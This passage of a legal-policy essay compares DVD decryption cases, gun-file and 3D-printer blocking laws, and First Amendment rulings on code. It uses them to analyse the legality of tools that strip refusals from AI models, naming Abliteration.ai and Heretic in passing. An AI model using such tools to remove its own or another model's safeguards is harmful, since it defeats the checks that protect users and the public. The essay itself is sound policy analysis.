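Corley also argued that an injunction was pointless because DeCSS was all over the internet. Kaplan admitted that this argument troubled him, but he rejected it, mainly because accepting it would reward defendants for persuading other people to break the law too. He added that a busy website could still supply DeCSS to someone who did not have it.

The same argument succeeded in California. The DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed CSS, had sued Andrew Bunner and many other website owners on 27 December 1999 for revealing trade secrets. According to the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), the industry's lawyers had sent 66 letters in November demanding that websites remove the program or links to it, but only about 25 of the sites came down. When the association sued, it counted at least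 118 web pages in 11 American states and 11 countries that had carried or linked to DeCSS, and about 93 were still doing so.

The lawsuit led to more efforts to spread the code. Protesters went to the courthouse the next day with diskettes and flyers that supposedly contained the code. They printed parts of it on T-shirts, and some people held contests for the best ideas for distributing it.

The trial judge ordered the defendants to stop posting DeCSS, reasoning that otherwise anyone who stole a secret could destroy it by posting it quickly and widely. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California held that such an order was compatible with free speech if trade-secret law justified it. The Court of Appeal then decided that trade-secret law did not justify the order. A trade secret has to be secret, and an order against disclosure cannot protect information that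 everyone interested already has.

The New York and California judges were equally uneasy about this. Both quoted the same sentence from an earlier case, in which a judge was "troubled" that any internet user could destroy valuable intellectual property by posting it. They reached different results because section 1201 prohibits supplying a tool however many other people supply it, whereas trade-secret law protects only information that is still secret. The California ruling was not a final judgment, and it rested partly on the lack of evidence about when Bunner posted the program. Without that date, nobody could show that CSS was still secret at the time.

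### Johansen and ElcomSoft

Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen under a general provision on breaking into data and asked for a 90-day suspended sentence. Norway did not yet have a law like section 1201 for films. An Oslo court acquitted him in January 2003, and the appeal court did the same that December. The IPKat (2004), an intellectual-property blog, reported that the prosecutors let the deadline for a further appeal pass.

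The appeal court acquitted Johansen mainly because he had bought his discs. Norwegian law allowed private copies, and the court held that a notice in small print on the cover could not take that right away. Unlike Kaplan, the court also believed that Johansen wanted to help create a Linux player. It noted that online copying was barely practical in 1999, when an uncompressed film took about 12 days to send over the faster kind of home telephone line.

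The prosecutors also argued that Johansen had helped others break the law. The Borgarting Appellate Court found no evidence that anyone had used DeCSS on an illegally acquired film. It then considered whether publishing a tool that people might misuse was itself a criminal attempt to aid that misuse. The court compared such tools to weapons and medicines, which people can sell legally even though some buyers will misuse them. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law, the court decided that possible misuse was not enough for a conviction as long as DeCSS also had a lawful use.

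This test is much easier to pass than section 1201's. An American court asks what a tool is primarily for, and having a few lawful users does not make it legal. Under the Norwegian court's reasoning, most dual-use tools would be legal to publish, probably including safeguard-removal tools, because researchers also use them.

American prosecutors had already lost a related case. ElcomSoft, a Russian company, sold a program that removed the restrictions on Adobe's e-books. In July 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, the program's lead engineer, in Las Vegas, where he had come to speak at the hacker conference Defcon. Prosecutors later put the company on trial instead, and a jury acquitted it in December 2002.

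The jurors thought the program was illegal, according to the legal news service Out-Law, but they were not convinced that the company had known this. The foreman said the jurors had found the DMCA confusing and could see how Russian executives might misunderstand it. ElcomSoft had also withdrawn the program within five days of a warning, after selling 25 copies. *ElcomSoft gets off*, an article on the Linux news site LWN, pointed out that a jury verdict like this would be of little use to later defendants. The acquittal made criminal cases look harder to win but did not change the civil ban.

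### 321 Studios and RealNetworks

The studios did much better in civil cases against companies. 321 Studios, a Missouri company, sold DVD X Copy, a popular program for making backup copies of films. In 2002, after an industry spokesperson accused the company of breaking the DMCA, it asked a federal court in California to declare the software legal. Judge Susan Illston ruled against it on 19 February 2004. She found that the software violated both trafficking bans and rejected the argument that DVD owners had a right to make backups, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2004) reported.

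Paramount and Twentieth Century Fox won a second injunction two weeks later. It barred 321 Studios from selling its copying software and from moving its assets without court approval, according to Stanford CIS (2004), a law school research centre. The company tried selling a version that could not decrypt films, but earned too little to pay for its appeal. The company closed at the start of August, as Metz (2004) reported in *DVD XCopy Maker Shuts Doors*.

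RealNetworks, a large Seattle company, tried to make a legal DVD copier. It paid about $30,000 for a CSS licence in 2007 and designed RealDVD, which saved a film to a computer's hard drive and added another layer of encryption to the copy. No major studio or record company had ever accused RealNetworks of infringing copyright. It had also won an early case under section 1201, against a company that got around the protection on RealNetworks' streaming service.

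A court stopped sales of RealDVD four days after its launch in September 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times' *RealDVD copying software dies in $4.5-million settlement* (2010). In August 2009 Judge Marilyn Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a longer injunction in *RealNetworks, Inc. v. DVD Copy Control Association, Inc* (2009). She held that the licence required the disc to be in the drive during playback, so RealDVD broke the contract as well as the DMCA. Loeb & Loeb's summary, *RealNetworks, Inc., et al. v. DVD Copy Control Association, Inc., et al* (2009), explains that fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, was not a defence to the DMCA claims.

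RealNetworks settled in March 2010, agreeing to pay the studios $4.5 million, accept a permanent ban and refund about 2,700 customers (RealNetworks, 2010). RealDVD was probably less useful to pirates than DeCSS because it put extra encryption on each copy. But RealNetworks had signed a contract and had money to lose, so the studios could stop it in days.

### Yuzu in 2024

Giving a program away does not protect its developers from a copyright owner who can find them, as a recent case over a video-game emulator shows. Yuzu was a free, open-source program that let people play Nintendo Switch games on a computer. Switch games are encrypted, and Yuzu decrypted them with keys that users had to supply. In February 2024 Nintendo sued Tropic Haze, the company behind Yuzu, in federal court in Rhode Island, accusing it of trafficking in a circumvention tool.

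Tropic Haze, which had been collecting donations from users, settled about a week later. It agreed to pay $2.4 million and stop distributing the program, so no court examined whether an emulator that comes without keys is a circumvention tool. Other programmers soon released versions based on Yuzu's code. That spring Nintendo had GitHub remove more than 8,500 copies, without having to sue the people who posted them. In 1999 the DVD industry had to write to each website separately, and most ignored the letters. A few large hosts now hold much more open-source code, which gives copyright owners a control point they lacked against DeCSS, although a host cannot delete copies on people's own computers.

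### Did the law succeed through commercial products?

Supporters of section 1201 can argue that it was never likely to stop programmers from sharing files, and that its real achievement was controlling what companies sold. Good evidence supports this. By 2009 more than 300 companies had CSS licences, all on the same terms, and the association could force products off the market if they broke the rules. Section 1201 made those licences hard to avoid. Without it, once the keys were public, a manufacturer could have built a copying machine without signing a licence, and the association would have had no contract to enforce.

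The studios' income is weaker evidence. They earned about $12.5 billion from DVD sales in 2007, according to figures in the RealNetworks case, even though free decryption programs had been available for eight years. That could be because the law kept DVD-copying products out of shops, or equally because DeCSS was never much of a threat.

Control over companies was also incomplete. CSS licences required players to respect region codes, which stop a disc sold in one part of the world from playing in another. Norwegian customers disliked these codes, and by 2003 they could buy authorised players with the restriction removed, in breach of the licence. The association evidently found it harder to make manufacturers follow a rule that many customers wanted to avoid.

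The claim is therefore right about products but unproven about copying. The law kept easy-to-use, well-advertised copying software from established companies off the American market, and that probably reduced copying by people who would not go looking for a free program. None of the courts had figures for how many people copied films, with or without such software. The export controls on encryption followed a similar pattern. Among removal tools, Abliteration.ai is much like 321 Studios, while Heretic is closer to DeCSS.

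### What the law cost researchers

Section 1201 has an exception for encryption research, but the conditions are strict. Researchers must have obtained the work lawfully, must need to circumvent the lock for their research, and must first make a good-faith effort to get permission. A court also considers whether they have suitable training or employment, whether they told the copyright owner what they found, and whether the way they published it advanced knowledge or helped infringers. They may build a tool and share it with collaborators or with someone checking their work, but the exception does not cover posting it publicly. Much of the early work on CSS came from self-taught programmers working in public, who would have trouble meeting these conditions.

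The exception for security testing requires authorisation from the owner or operator of the computer system. The exemptions granted every three years do not help much with publication. Researchers with an exemption can break a lock and describe the flaw, but they risk a trafficking claim if they release the working program that would let others check the result.

Sklyarov's arrest showed foreign programmers that a trip to an American conference could end in jail. The digital-rights group EFF read the ElcomSoft verdict as a warning to prosecutors who wanted to imprison toolmakers, but it came 17 months after the arrest. ElcomSoft was selling a product, so its case is less relevant to academic work than that of Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist. In April 2001 Felten and his colleagues withdrew a paper on weaknesses in digital music protection after the recording industry warned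 them in a letter that they might be liable under the DMCA. They presented it that August, after the industry said it would not sue.

A four-month delay to one paper is a small harm, but nobody knows how many other researchers dropped a project or never started one. Some researchers still consider the risk serious. Matthew Green, the cryptographer who wrote about the FREAK attack, challenged section 1201 on free-speech grounds in *Green v. Department of Justice* because he feared liability for publishing his own security research.

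## Have laws against printable gun files kept them out of circulation?

Ready-to-print gun files are still easy to find, even though the US government has required a licence to post them on the open internet since May 2013, except for a few days in July 2018. The rules had more effect on Defense Distributed, the group behind the first printable pistol, which took files down, went to court and began screening its customers. Several states now also restrict sharing the files. In 2026 New York and California passed laws meant to make printers block the printing of guns, but neither requirement has taken effect.

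### The Liberator and the State Department's letter

Von Sohsten writes in *Is Code Protected Speech?*, a University of Richmond law journal article, that Cody Wilson founded Defense Distributed in 2012 to make the state's power to regulate firearms technologically irrelevant. The group posted the files for its Liberator pistol in May 2013 and counted about 100,000 downloads in two days. Within days, the State Department wrote to Wilson and told him to remove the files.

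The letter treated the files as "technical data" under the same arms export rules that had once covered encryption, so posting them on an open website required prior approval. Defense Distributed complied, but other people had already copied the files to sharing sites where Wilson could not delete them. The letter came too late to keep the Liberator files out of circulation, but it stopped the group from posting its next designs.

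### The Fifth Circuit's refusal

Defense Distributed sued the State Department in a Texas federal court in 2015, arguing that the approval requirement was a prior restraint. It asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would let it post files while the case continued. The trial judge refused, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal in 2016.

Judges normally weigh four things before granting such an order: whether the side requesting it is likely to win, whether that side would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, which side stands to lose more, and the public interest. The Fifth Circuit's majority considered only the last two. Wrongly refusing the order would delay Defense Distributed's publication, while wrongly granting it would leave the files on the internet permanently, even if the government later won. The majority therefore sided with the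 government and expressly left open whether the files were protected speech.

This reasoning would favour the government in almost any dispute over posting a file, because nobody can recall a file once it is online. It was stronger for designs the group had not yet posted than for the Liberator, which, like DeCSS in the California case, could no longer be recalled.

The dissenting judge accused the majority of not taking the First Amendment seriously. In the judge's view, the government was restricting lawful, unclassified information simply by invoking national security. Von Sohsten adds that the judge also objected to the licensing system, because officials had almost complete freedom to refuse licenses and courts could not meaningfully review their decisions. Encryption exporters had faced the same system in the 1990s.

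### The settlement and the states' lawsuit

In early April 2018 the government was still telling the Texas court that printed weapons threatened world peace and national security, but by the end of the month it had settled. According to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019), the State Department agreed to change the munitions list temporarily to let the group distribute its files immediately, and to send the group a letter authorising it to publish the files online. A State Department spokesman later said the Justice Department had advised settling because the government would probably have lost on First Amendment grounds.

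Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle. On 31 July 2018, a few days after the change took effect, a federal judge there blocked it, and in November 2019 he struck it down.

That restored the export rules, but they do not stop one American from sending a file to another inside the country. Defense Distributed went on supplying American customers. Knapp (2026) reports in *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* that it tried mailing USB drives and memory cards, then returned to online distribution with encrypted transfers and screened out foreign users. The litigation had turned Defense Distributed's free public download into a restricted service, but it had no such effect on people who shared copies anonymously.

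### The move to the Commerce Department

While the settlement was in dispute, the government was moving most ordinary firearms from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient one. The two departments proposed this on 24 May 2018. The State Department reasoned that these guns, many of them sold in ordinary shops, gave the United States no critical military or intelligence advantage.

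Control of the files would move to Commerce along with control of the guns. Commerce's rules exclude published material, so a gun file would have escaped control as soon as somebody posted it online. Between 12% and 33% of the public comments raised concerns about printable guns, according to the Ninth Circuit's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021). Commerce had at first planned no changes to its own rules, but after reading the comments it added an exception that keeps certain gun files under control even after publication. State and Commerce both issued their final rules on 23 January 2020.

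Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued the same day. Their brief, quoted in Everytown's *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key*, argued that the transfer "would effectively deregulate" the files. Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, agreed. The trial judge blocked the transfer of the files in March 2020, persuaded by a mainly procedural argument that Commerce had not followed the proper steps when it added the exception. Commerce had written that exception to address concerns like the states'.

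A divided Ninth Circuit panel lifted that order on 27 April 2021. It held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing either department's decision about which list an item belongs on, and it did not consider whether Commerce's controls were good enough. Judge Robert Whaley dissented because he thought the ruling would let the new system escape proper oversight. Limits on judicial review, which had worked against the publisher in Texas, now worked against the states that wanted tighter control. Control of the files passed to Commerce on 26 May 2021, according to the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021).

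### What the Commerce rule covers

The exception is a single paragraph in the regulation that defines published information, which the government's online edition gives as the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. It applies when three conditions are met:

- The software or technology is for producing a complete firearm, or its frame or receiver, the main part to which the other parts attach.
- Somebody has made it available by posting it on the internet in electronic form.
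- It is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled milling machine or similar equipment.

Anyone who wants to post such a file must first get a licence. A design file meets the third condition if software can turn it into machine instructions with little or no extra work by the user, according to guidance from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security quoted in the Federal Register notice. Without that reading, people could avoid the rule by posting a file one step short of machine-ready.

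The exception does not cover files for most other gun parts, or drawings that a skilled person would have to turn into a working file. It also applies only to internet posting, so a printed book of the same designs would still count as published. The government similarly left the PGP book alone.

The paragraph just before it also takes a kind of functional code, published encryption software, out of the publication exclusion. But a person who publishes encryption code has to email the government at most, while a person who wants to post a gun file has to ask permission and may be refused. The government can therefore control a published file without treating all code alike, if it can define the file precisely. The gun rule defines its files by describing a physical product and the machines that make it.

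Wording a law precisely does not make it much easier to enforce. The government can find a company in Texas, but it has little power over a designer who posts files from abroad under a false name.

### New Jersey's law

State laws can cover transfers between Americans, which export rules do not. New Jersey acted first against Defense Distributed. Its attorney general sent the group a cease-and-desist letter in July 2018, and the legislature passed a criminal law later that year.

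New Jersey's law bars people without a manufacturer's licence from printing guns. It also bars anyone from sending an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions that "may be used" to print a gun or any of its parts, including receivers and magazines. This restriction is broader than the Commerce rule in most respects because it covers magazines and smaller parts, and private transfers as well as public posting. But it applies only to files sent to people in New Jersey. According to Josh C's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*, a 2022 amendment raised the offence from the third degree to the second. In New Jersey, that generally means five to ten years in prison instead of three to five.

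"May be used" describes what a file can do, so a sender cannot avoid liability by pointing to a harmless motive. That makes violations easier to prosecute than they would be under a purpose test, but the law might also cover a file that is mainly for something else. The Third Circuit rejected an argument that the phrase was too vague when it dismissed Defense Distributed's challenge in February 2026.

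The group responded by screening out New Jersey residents along with foreigners, so a criminal law in one state changed how a company in another state did business. But New Jersey residents can still get the file through a friend in Pennsylvania or from a site that does not ask where visitors live, and nobody has counted how many do.

### California, Washington and Colorado

California relies largely on civil lawsuits. Anyone who knowingly distributes gun-making code to people in the state can be sued, with exceptions for recipients such as licensed manufacturers, the armed forces, police and forensic laboratories. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) also describes a rule for companies that sell printers and milling machines. If a company markets its machines to people who want to make guns, and sells them without checking that the buyer may lawfully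 do so, a court presumes that it knowingly or recklessly helped them break the law unless it proves otherwise. This is a purpose test that uses advertising as evidence, like the marketing ground in section 1201. Since January 2026, facilitating the unlawful manufacture of guns has also been a separate crime in California, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Releases Informational Bulletin on New Ghost Gun Laws*.

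Washington State began with a narrower law, which its governor signed in May 2019. It banned sending printable gun files to people already barred from owning guns (Albright 2019). But someone who posts a file on a public website does not know who will download it.

In March 2026 Washington's legislature passed a much broader law, by 58 votes to 38 in the House and 29 to 18 in the Senate. *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2320* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) defines "digital firearm manufacturing code" as digital instructions that may be used to program a printer or milling machine to make a gun, a frame or receiver (even an unfinished one), a magazine or certain illegal parts. NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, objects that the law bars private individuals from possessing such files as well as sharing them. The governor signed the bill on 24 March, according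 to Everytown's *Washington Governor Signs Landmark Bill to Address Threat of 3D-Printed Ghost Guns* (2026).

Colorado, by contrast, bans printing guns but not distributing the instructions. Its legislators proposed to ban both, but Governor Jared Polis told them he would veto the bill unless they dropped the ban on instructions, and they did, as the Craig Daily Press' *To avoid governor’s veto, Colorado Democrats drop key provision from bill* (2026) reports. Polis's office did not explain his objection, although critics had raised the First Amendment. Polis signed the narrower bill on 4 May, and it took effect on 1 July. Printing a gun or gun component is now a misdemeanour for a first offence and a felony after that, with exceptions for licensed manufacturers and certified gunsmithing courses. One sponsor, Senator Tom Sullivan, has signalled that he will try again to ban distributing the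 instructions after Polis leaves office in 2027.

Colorado's law avoids most of the free-speech problem because it punishes making a gun. But police usually have to find a printed gun or part before they can enforce the law.

### Possession bans in Australia and Canada

Some other countries have made it a crime just to possess the files. The Australian state of New South Wales did this in 2015, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Licensed manufacturers are exempt, and the law provides some defences, including one for people who did not know they had the file. Police there can charge someone who has the designs before that person has printed anything.

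Canada added a similar offence in December 2023, with a maximum sentence of ten years, but it applies only to people who have the data in order to manufacture or traffic in guns illegally. A Canadian researcher who keeps a file to study it therefore commits no offence, but prosecutors must prove a defendant's purpose to get a conviction.

These laws can be enforced without finding whoever posted the file, which is their main advantage over the Commerce rule. They don't remove copies from foreign websites, and police in both countries have continued to seize printed guns. A possession ban is probably most useful as an extra charge against someone the police are already investigating, since downloads at home are hard to detect. Such a ban would also be hard to adopt in the United States, where the First Amendment gives readers and publishers some protection.

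### Printers that refuse

Bans on printable gun files try to restrict something that many people can supply. In 2026 legislators turned to a smaller group, the companies that make and sell 3D printers.

New York acted first, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed its law on 27 May as part of the state budget, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*, an article on the trade site 3DPrint.com. Under *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*, "blocking technology" must stop a printer from starting any job until a detection program has evaluated the file and found that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The law's definition of a printer includes machines that cut material away as well as those that build objects in layers.

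The state has not yet decided how this should work. A group of experts has a year from its first meeting to recommend minimum standards, and the state's criminal justice division then has nine months to write the rules. If the experts conclude that the technology is not feasible, the division does not have to write any rules unless they later decide that it is. The requirement will not begin before 2029, according to Lieb's Associated Press report, *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (2026).

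The most likely method is to compare the shape of each design with a library of known gun parts and refuse anything too similar. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, an Ohio company that develops software for this kind of search, told Lieb that the technique is mature and ready to use. But Physna would benefit if printer makers had to buy such software, and searching a parts catalogue is easier than catching people who are trying to avoid detection.

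New York's law lets the state itself build a library of printable gun files, including from scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with printer makers and software firms. The state would then maintain an up-to-date collection of the files it wants to keep from the public, so the law requires safeguards against leaks.

### False matches and altered designs

Many harmless objects have the same shapes as gun parts. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) gave Lieb the examples of a pipe and an S-shaped wall hook. Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* quotes a similar objection from Phillip Torrone of the electronics company Adafruit. He says a detector would have to recognise every possible gun component without flagging the tubes, brackets and gears that people print all the time.

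Because few print jobs are for gun parts, even printers with an accurate detector could refuse mostly harmless jobs. Suppose that one job in 10,000 is for a gun part, and that the detector catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million jobs, 100 would be for gun parts, and the printers would refuse 99 of them. They would also refuse 9,999 harmless jobs, so only about one refusal in a hundred would be correct. Nobody knows the real rates, but a detector would have to wrongly flag far fewer than 1% of harmless jobs for ordinary users not to notice it.

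Designers can make the detector less sensitive, but then people could get a gun part past it by altering the shape slightly. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, expects criminals to do that or to take their printing elsewhere. His association supports the New York and California legislation, but he told Lieb that "it's not going to work" and called it more of a political statement. Mir also worries about privacy, because a printer might have to send every design, including unreleased products and artists' work, to a remote service for checking.

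### California's law and open-source software

California's bill, AB 2047, addressed these objections more directly. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee considered in June 2026 required the state's Department of Justice to set acceptable rates for false matches and missed guns, but the standards could not require perfect detection. Manufacturers would have had to certify each model by March 2029, and shops could not have sold uncertified printers after December 2029.

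The committee's analysis describes two main ways to build the block. The first puts the detector in the printer's built-in software, so that the machine checks every file it receives. The second puts it in the program that prepares designs for printing, and makes the printer accept jobs only from that program. Either method conflicts with open-source printing, because many owners use free software that they can change or replace, and so could remove the detector. The bill allowed blocking methods compatible with open-source software, but only if they were at least as hard to defeat.

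Legislators also proposed making it a misdemeanour to disable the block. This would have been the closest thing in American gun law to a ban on safeguard-removal tools, since it would have punished people for removing a safeguard the manufacturer had installed. According to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*, EFF argued that the provision would effectively criminalise third-party open-source software. An early draft would have punished anyone who knowingly passed on a modified printer. The June version required an intent to help people make guns unlawfully. This partly answered EFF's objection, because it would have protected hobbyists who replaced the software for other reasons, but it would also have made cases harder to prove.

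Amendments removed most of this in August. According to Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*, they replaced the fixed deadlines with a wait for ASTM International, a private organisation that writes technical standards. The bill became law on 26 September 2026. The official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) no longer mentions a crime of disabling the block.

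California must check every three months, starting by July 2027, whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, the state has up to two years to issue guidance or regulations. After that, shops may sell only printers that comply. If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the state can stop checking. Printers that people already own are exempt (Udinmwen, 2026, *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*).

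Stevenson (2026), in *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor's Decision*, doubts that ASTM will ever publish such a standard and considers the law "effectively neutered" without one. Stevenson runs a 3D-printing news site and opposed the bill, but he is right about how it works. California and New York have both passed requirements that take effect only if experts agree they are possible. A separate printer bill in Washington stalled in March 2026, according to Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls* (2026).

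A printer maker is still a better control point than a website, because it has a factory, a brand and shops that stock its products. But Decker estimates that about three million printers were already in use by 2026. Those machines will keep working, and buyers can get printers from other states.

### How many printed guns do police recover?

The best-known official figures are for "privately made" guns, which include both printed guns and guns assembled from kits. According to a Justice Department report that Lieb cites, police sent federal authorities about 1,600 such guns linked to crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. The report did not include a separate figure for printed guns.

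The federal firearms bureau handles more than 600,000 police requests to trace guns each year. Privately made guns of every kind probably accounted for less than 5% of those requests in 2023, and the share for printed guns must have been smaller.

Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 2047, told the committee that Everytown, which counted printed guns separately, found a 1,000% increase in recoveries between 2020 and 2024. Printed guns were rare in 2020, so eleven times as many could still be a fairly small number.

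Bauer-Kahan also cited a recent case in Santa Rosa, where police seized three printers and 167 guns. This is a weaker example than it seems, because 150 of the guns had serial numbers that someone had obliterated, so they probably came from a factory. The printers might have made some of the others, or parts for them.

Printed guns have played a part in some serious crimes. Police say the person who killed UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in New York in 2024 probably used one. A far-right attacker who killed two people in Halle, Germany, in October 2019 carried homemade weapons, some with printed parts. These cases show the danger is real but are too few to reveal a trend.

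The rise in recoveries while the bans were in force does not show that banning the files failed. 3D printers became much cheaper and more common in the same years. Decker estimates that the number worldwide grew from about 30,000 in 2012 to over three million, and some models now cost a few hundred dollars. Recoveries might have risen even faster without the bans. Police have also become better at recognising printed guns, so part of the increase may come from more careful counting.

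Other laws changed at the same time. New Jersey banned unlicensed printing and file-sharing in the same statute, so a fall in printed guns there would not show which ban had worked. The federal government tightened its regulation of gun kits in 2022, which may have pushed some people from kits to printers. According to Everytown, eleven states generally prohibit printed guns and six more require serial numbers on them. These states also differ from the rest in many other ways.

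Comparing states would not solve the problem either, because files cross state lines. If a New Jersey resident downloads a design from a foreign site, the state still counts as having a ban, even though the ban did not affect that person. Police reports on recovered guns also seldom show where or when the maker got the file. To estimate how many guns a ban on files had prevented, a researcher would need that information and counts of printed guns in each state before and after its law changed.

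## Does the First Amendment protect code that removes a safeguard?

The First Amendment protects some of this code, and how strongly depends mostly on what a law restricts. A research paper on removing refusals would have strong protection. The readable source code of a removal program would have some protection, although a carefully written ban on supplying the program could survive. A company renting out a modified model would have the least. American courts have not yet ruled on safeguard-removal tools, so these predictions are based on cases about encryption, DVDs and guns.

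Judges distinguish coverage from protection. The First Amendment covers an activity if the government must justify restricting it as a limit on speech, and protects the activity only if that justification fails. A defendant can therefore persuade a court that code is speech and still lose, as the magazine that published DeCSS did.

### Karn and the exportable book

In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department about exporting *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. The department replied that the book was in the public domain and outside its control, according to EFF's *Legal Cases*, an archive of the dispute. Karn also asked about a disk of source code from the book. That October the U.S. Department of State (1994) rejected his appeal and confirmed that the disk was a "defense article" on the Munitions List. He therefore needed a licence to export the disk, though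 not the book.

Karn sued and lost in March 1996. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, the trial judge, Richey (1996), called the case a classic example of how the courts "can become needlessly invoked". He assumed that the code was speech, but held that the government regulated the disk because it made encryption easier, regardless of the ideas it contained.

The encryption rules changed while Karn was appealing, and the appeals court sent the case back to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in 1997, according to a brief the government filed there. Richey's decision binds no other judge, but the encryption regulation still in force relies on the same argument about function.

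### What Bernstein decided, and for how long

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, described an encryption method called Snuffle in a paper and in source code. The State Department refused him permission to publish either. Judge Marilyn Patel held in 1996 that the source code was speech. In 1997 she struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint, partly because they treated encryption software differently from other software.

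Two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her in May 1999, but on narrower grounds. The majority considered source code expressive when cryptographers used it to state ideas precisely and to check one another's work. The dissenting judge called encryption source code "a building tool" whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

Before a computer can run source code, another program must translate it into object code, the machine's own instructions, which few people can read. Krause (2026) points out in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the panel expressed no opinion on whether object code is protected, because the parties had given it no evidence of how people used object code to communicate. Mark and Scher (2025) are therefore mistaken when they write in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of possible AI restrictions, that the panel denied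 object code protection.

Bernstein's case did not settle that all code is protected speech, though people often cite it as having done so. On 30 September 1999, a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case, and Chief Judge Hug withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, Hug 1999). The government then relaxed the rules before the larger panel could decide. The case went back to the trial court, which found nothing left to decide, according to NRA-ILA.

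The opinion therefore has no legal force, although judges still cite its reasoning. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks that even the reasoning supports only a modest claim. He argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that code can be speech, but that a court must still ask whether a particular piece of code is speech and which aspect of it the government is regulating.

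### Junger's broader rule

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can.

The court held that the First Amendment covered the code because people could use it to communicate. Unlike the Ninth Circuit panel, it did not consider how people actually used the code. What the code could make a computer do would matter only later, when a judge applied intermediate scrutiny to the restriction. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed that test.

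*Junger* still binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. It is the most helpful appeals decision for someone who publishes a removal program, but it does not guarantee a win.

The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected that everything communicates information about itself. Handing somebody a new padlock might be the best way to explain it, and robbing a bank can teach others how to rob one. If that were enough, almost any conduct would count as speech. Kerr's objection is strong against a rule that treats all source code as speech, but weaker when programmers are discussing a method, as Bernstein's colleagues were.

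### Corley and the computer as audience

The DeCSS case reached the Second Circuit in 2001 as *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. The court considered who was receiving the communication. It held that commands to a computer are never protected speech, but that a program's communication with an ordinary user may be protected, depending on whether it conveys something to the user's mind or merely makes the machine act.

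The court relied on its decision from a year earlier about a program that told customers when to trade currencies. The seller had designed the program so that customers would follow its signals without using their own judgment. Requiring a person to click a button does not turn that kind of product into speech.

The Second Circuit treated both the source code and the object code of DeCSS as speech because a trained person could learn something from either. But it upheld the injunction under intermediate scrutiny. Section 1201, the ban on circumvention tools, applied to DeCSS because the program could instruct a computer to decrypt a DVD, regardless of what a reader might learn from it.

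The decision is still binding in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and it is the closest precedent for a ban on removal programs. Congress had banned a tool for defeating a manufacturer's built-in restriction, and the court upheld the ban even though it accepted that the tool's code was speech.

### Green's challenge to section 1201

The cryptographer Matthew Green and the inventor Andrew "bunnie" Huang challenged section 1201 in 2016 with EFF's help. They argued that the law was invalid both as applied to their own projects and on its face, meaning in general.

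In December 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to block the law challenged in *Green v. DOJ* while the plaintiffs' claims continued. The government did not dispute that the First Amendment covered the plaintiffs' code, and the court said that writing and communicating code qualifies as speech. The Association of American Publishers, which supported the government, describes the ruling as a rejection of the plaintiffs' individual claims. That overstates the ruling. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's summary, *Matthew Green v. DOJ*, the court had only denied a preliminary injunction and sent the case back for further proceedings.

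The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge to section 1201 as a whole on 2 August 2024, in *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024). The court held that the section regulates conduct, according to Mondaq's *DC Circuit Rejects First Amendment Challenge to the DMCA*. Circumventing a lock and selling the technology to do it are not in themselves expressive, and the publishers' association says the court likened the ban to an ordinary law against trespass.

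Green and Huang offered examples of users whom the law might wrongly restrict, such as a teacher who decrypts a DVD for a class. But a court can strike down a law for covering too much speech only if its invalid uses are substantial compared with its valid ones. The examples did not show that, and the exemptions for education reduced the burden on speech, according to Mondaq's *Digital Rights Digital Wrongs The DMCA Lives On*.

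The two rulings are consistent. Most applications of section 1201 involve no expression, so the law survives as a whole, but a researcher who publishes code to explain a flaw may still have a valid claim. A challenge to a ban on removal tools would probably be stronger if it defended a specific researcher's publication than if it attacked the entire statute.

### The Third Circuit on gun files

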